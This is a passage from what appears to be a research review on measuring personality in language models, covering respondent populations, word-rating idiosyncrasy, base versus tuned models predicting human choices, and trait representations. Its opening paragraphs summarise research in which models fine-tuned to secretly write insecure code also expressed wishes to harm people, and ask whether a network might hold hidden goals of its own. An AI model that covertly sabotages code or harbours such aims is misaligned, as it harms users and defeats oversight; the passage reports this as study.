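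Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. They argue that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. Lulla and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since models trained on dark-triad questionnaire answers also chose harm more often in dilemmas.

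Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a model learned from written statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of this. Learning a description of a character can therefore change how a model behaves, which blurs the line between a trained self-description and a trait. This does not always happen, since self-reports have predicted behaviour poorly in other tests.

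Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has goals of its own. It might play the Assistant to serve such goals, or it might work like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims beyond simulating it accurately. A questionnaire cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a network that played the Assistant perfectly would give the Assistant's answers in both cases.

### Why it matters what counts as a respondent

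Factor analysis needs a population, and researchers have used three. Some run one model many times, some give one model many characters, and others test many models. If the effects simply add up, each score has the form

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the character + variation between runs

When one model answers a questionnaire 400 times with the same prompt, its scores vary only from run to run. If it is assigned many characters, its scores also vary by character. When many models answer without assigned characters, their scores differ mostly because the models differ.

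A relationship found in one population may not hold in another. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. Agreeableness and neuroticism could likewise be negatively correlated across the characters a model plays, uncorrelated across its repeated runs, and positively correlated across models if some models give higher ratings to everything.

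The differing results on factor structure and reliability are therefore compatible. Peereboom and colleagues analysed repeated runs, Serapio-García and colleagues varied the character, and Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state, because most people use them that way.

Even the third population is hard to define. Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents because each is trained separately, but they call the definition of a "model individual" an open question. Two Llama models, for instance, may be closely related rather than independent.

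The choice also affects what a score can mean. *From Prompts to Constructs* separates describing a model from using it to simulate people. A claim that a model simulates people also requires its answers to reproduce those of a specified human population, even when the wording changes. A claim that a model is anxious requires evidence that the model has something corresponding to anxiety, and that the score changes when this does. The paper notes that anxiety in people presupposes a self that persists over time and a body that threats can harm.

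### Individual differences without a questionnaire

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for stable differences between models by having them rate words. Ten instruction-tuned open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing, concrete or moral each word is. Each model rated every word five times at temperature 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings in total. The analysis divided each rating into five parts:

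rating = overall average + word + model + combination of model and word + noise

The word part is what the models' answers have in common. The model part is response bias. The combination is how one model's answer for a particular word differs from what the other two parts would give, which Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy. If the models differed only in response bias, idiosyncrasy would be zero.

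On average, idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance, agreement about words for 32.1 per cent, and bias and noise for about 51 per cent. Idiosyncrasy was lowest for how pleasant a word is (4.8 per cent) and highest for whether it seems masculine or feminine (34.0 per cent). It also followed a pattern, since a model's departures on 13 scales predicted its departures on the remaining one 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as other models' departures did.

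Some of this idiosyncrasy may still be a response style. Suppose one model rates three words 1, 5 and 9, while another rates them 4, 5 and 6. The order and average are the same, so the analysis counts the difference as idiosyncrasy rather than bias, although the first model may just use more of the scale.

The result is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding about questionnaires. A trait score averages many items, so models could disagree about thousands of particular words and still score nearly the same on each broad trait. The result also does not show that models are individuals in the way people are, because Kriegmair and Wulff did not apply the same analysis to individual human raters, and they leave open whether the differences predict what models do elsewhere.

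### Four meanings of "humanlike"

A model could be called humanlike if its average scores are close to people's. By this standard, post-training often makes models less humanlike, because it raises agreeableness above the human average and lowers neuroticism below it. But a base model can be close to the average by accident. A model that ignored the items and scored 3.0 on each BFI-2 trait would be only 0.07 points from the average neuroticism score in Bodroža and colleagues' human sample, though 0.92 points from the average openness score.

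A model could also be humanlike by varying as much as people do. Tuned models vary less from run to run than base models, at least when researchers sample their answers. But human norms describe differences between people, so the closer comparison would be with differences between models, which are small.

A model can also be humanlike in how its traits correlate. In people, for example, agreeable respondents tend to be less neurotic. Han and colleagues found that more traits predicted self-regulation in tuned models than in base models, mostly in the same directions as in people. According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, a trained preference for desirable answers can inflate such correlations until the traits merge into one. Because of this preference, a model's traits may correlate in the same directions as people's but much more strongly.

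Training can make a model's average scores less humanlike while making the correlations among its scores more humanlike. In this invented example, a base model and its tuned version each play the same four characters.

| | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Averages | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 3.7 and 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Base model | 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | 2.9, 3.3, 2.7, 3.1 | 3.7 and 3.0 | 0 |
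| Tuned model | 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8 | 2.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.0 | 4.5 and 2.1 | −0.4 |

The base model's average scores match people's exactly, but its agreeableness and calmness are uncorrelated. The tuned model averages 0.8 points too high on agreeableness and 0.9 points too high on calmness, yet the correlation between the two traits matches the human one. A correlation depends only on how far each score is from its own average, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The scores are equally spread out in both versions, so variation is a separate question from averages and correlations.

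Finally, a model could share people's response biases. Like people, many models describe themselves more favourably when it is obvious that they are being tested, but response bias explains far more of the differences between models than of the differences between people. We can't tell whether post-training widened that gap without the same analysis of base models.

### Do tuned models predict people less well?

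The largest comparison of base and tuned models measures how well they predict people's choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The tasks included gambling, economic games, memory tests and judging whether a string of letters is a word. They measured the probability that each model, from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, gave to the participant's actual response.

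Their measure is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose option A and the rest choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.60 averages 0.67, while one that gives it 0.99 averages 1.85, because it scores very badly whenever someone chooses B. Both models would pick A as the more likely choice and be right 60 per cent of the time.

Tuned models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average effect size was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. Overconfidence cannot fully explain the gap, because tuned models were also less accurate at picking the most likely choice. The gap was largest in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models absorb people's language and mental shortcuts from text, and that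 training for correct answers then overwrites some of this.

These effects are consistent but small by the standards of psychology, where even 0.2 is usually called a small effect. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also improved over those generations, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean that newer tuned models predict people worse than older ones did.

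Post-training need not have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments, predicted choices in new tasks better, by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect depends on what the model is trained to do, and developers normally train assistants to be helpful and correct. Writing style seems to move in the same direction as choices. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training makes generated text less like human writing.

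An assistant can write like a person with feelings and still be a poor guide to what people choose, so there may be no conflict with Anthropic's *persona selection model* statement, which describes humanlike behaviour as the default for an assistant. The examples that Marks and colleagues give are expressions of emotion and phrases such as "our ancestors", which they trace to the human characters in the training text. Binz and colleagues also attribute the humanlike part to the original training.

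Binz and colleagues also tested whether describing a participant helped models predict that person, by adding an interview with details such as age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations in both base and tuned models. A model can therefore play a described character consistently without predicting the person described. However, the transcripts already contained each participant's earlier choices, so the description may have had little to add.

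### Does a model organise traits as people do?

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares one tuned model's internal activity with people's ideas of which traits go together. The human data came from volunteers who rated 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits counted as similar if characters who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other.

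The researchers prompted Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to describe what a character at each end of a trait scale would do in various situations. They averaged the model's internal activity for each end and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction for each of 385 traits. They then measured how similar every pair of directions was.

The human and model similarities between traits correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 without near-synonyms, which people rate almost identically. The two main dimensions in the model were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of others. The prompts named well-known characters, which strengthened the match. In a smaller set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with the names and 0.64 without them.

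This is good evidence that the model has learned how people connect traits. It fits the idea that the network can simulate many characters, but it does not show which traits the default assistant has. Traits may also go together more neatly in impressions of fictional characters than in real people, since writers often make villains bad in several ways at once. Geng and colleagues tested only one model and did not test whether it uses this structure when it writes. They also did not test its base version, so the match could have existed before post-training.
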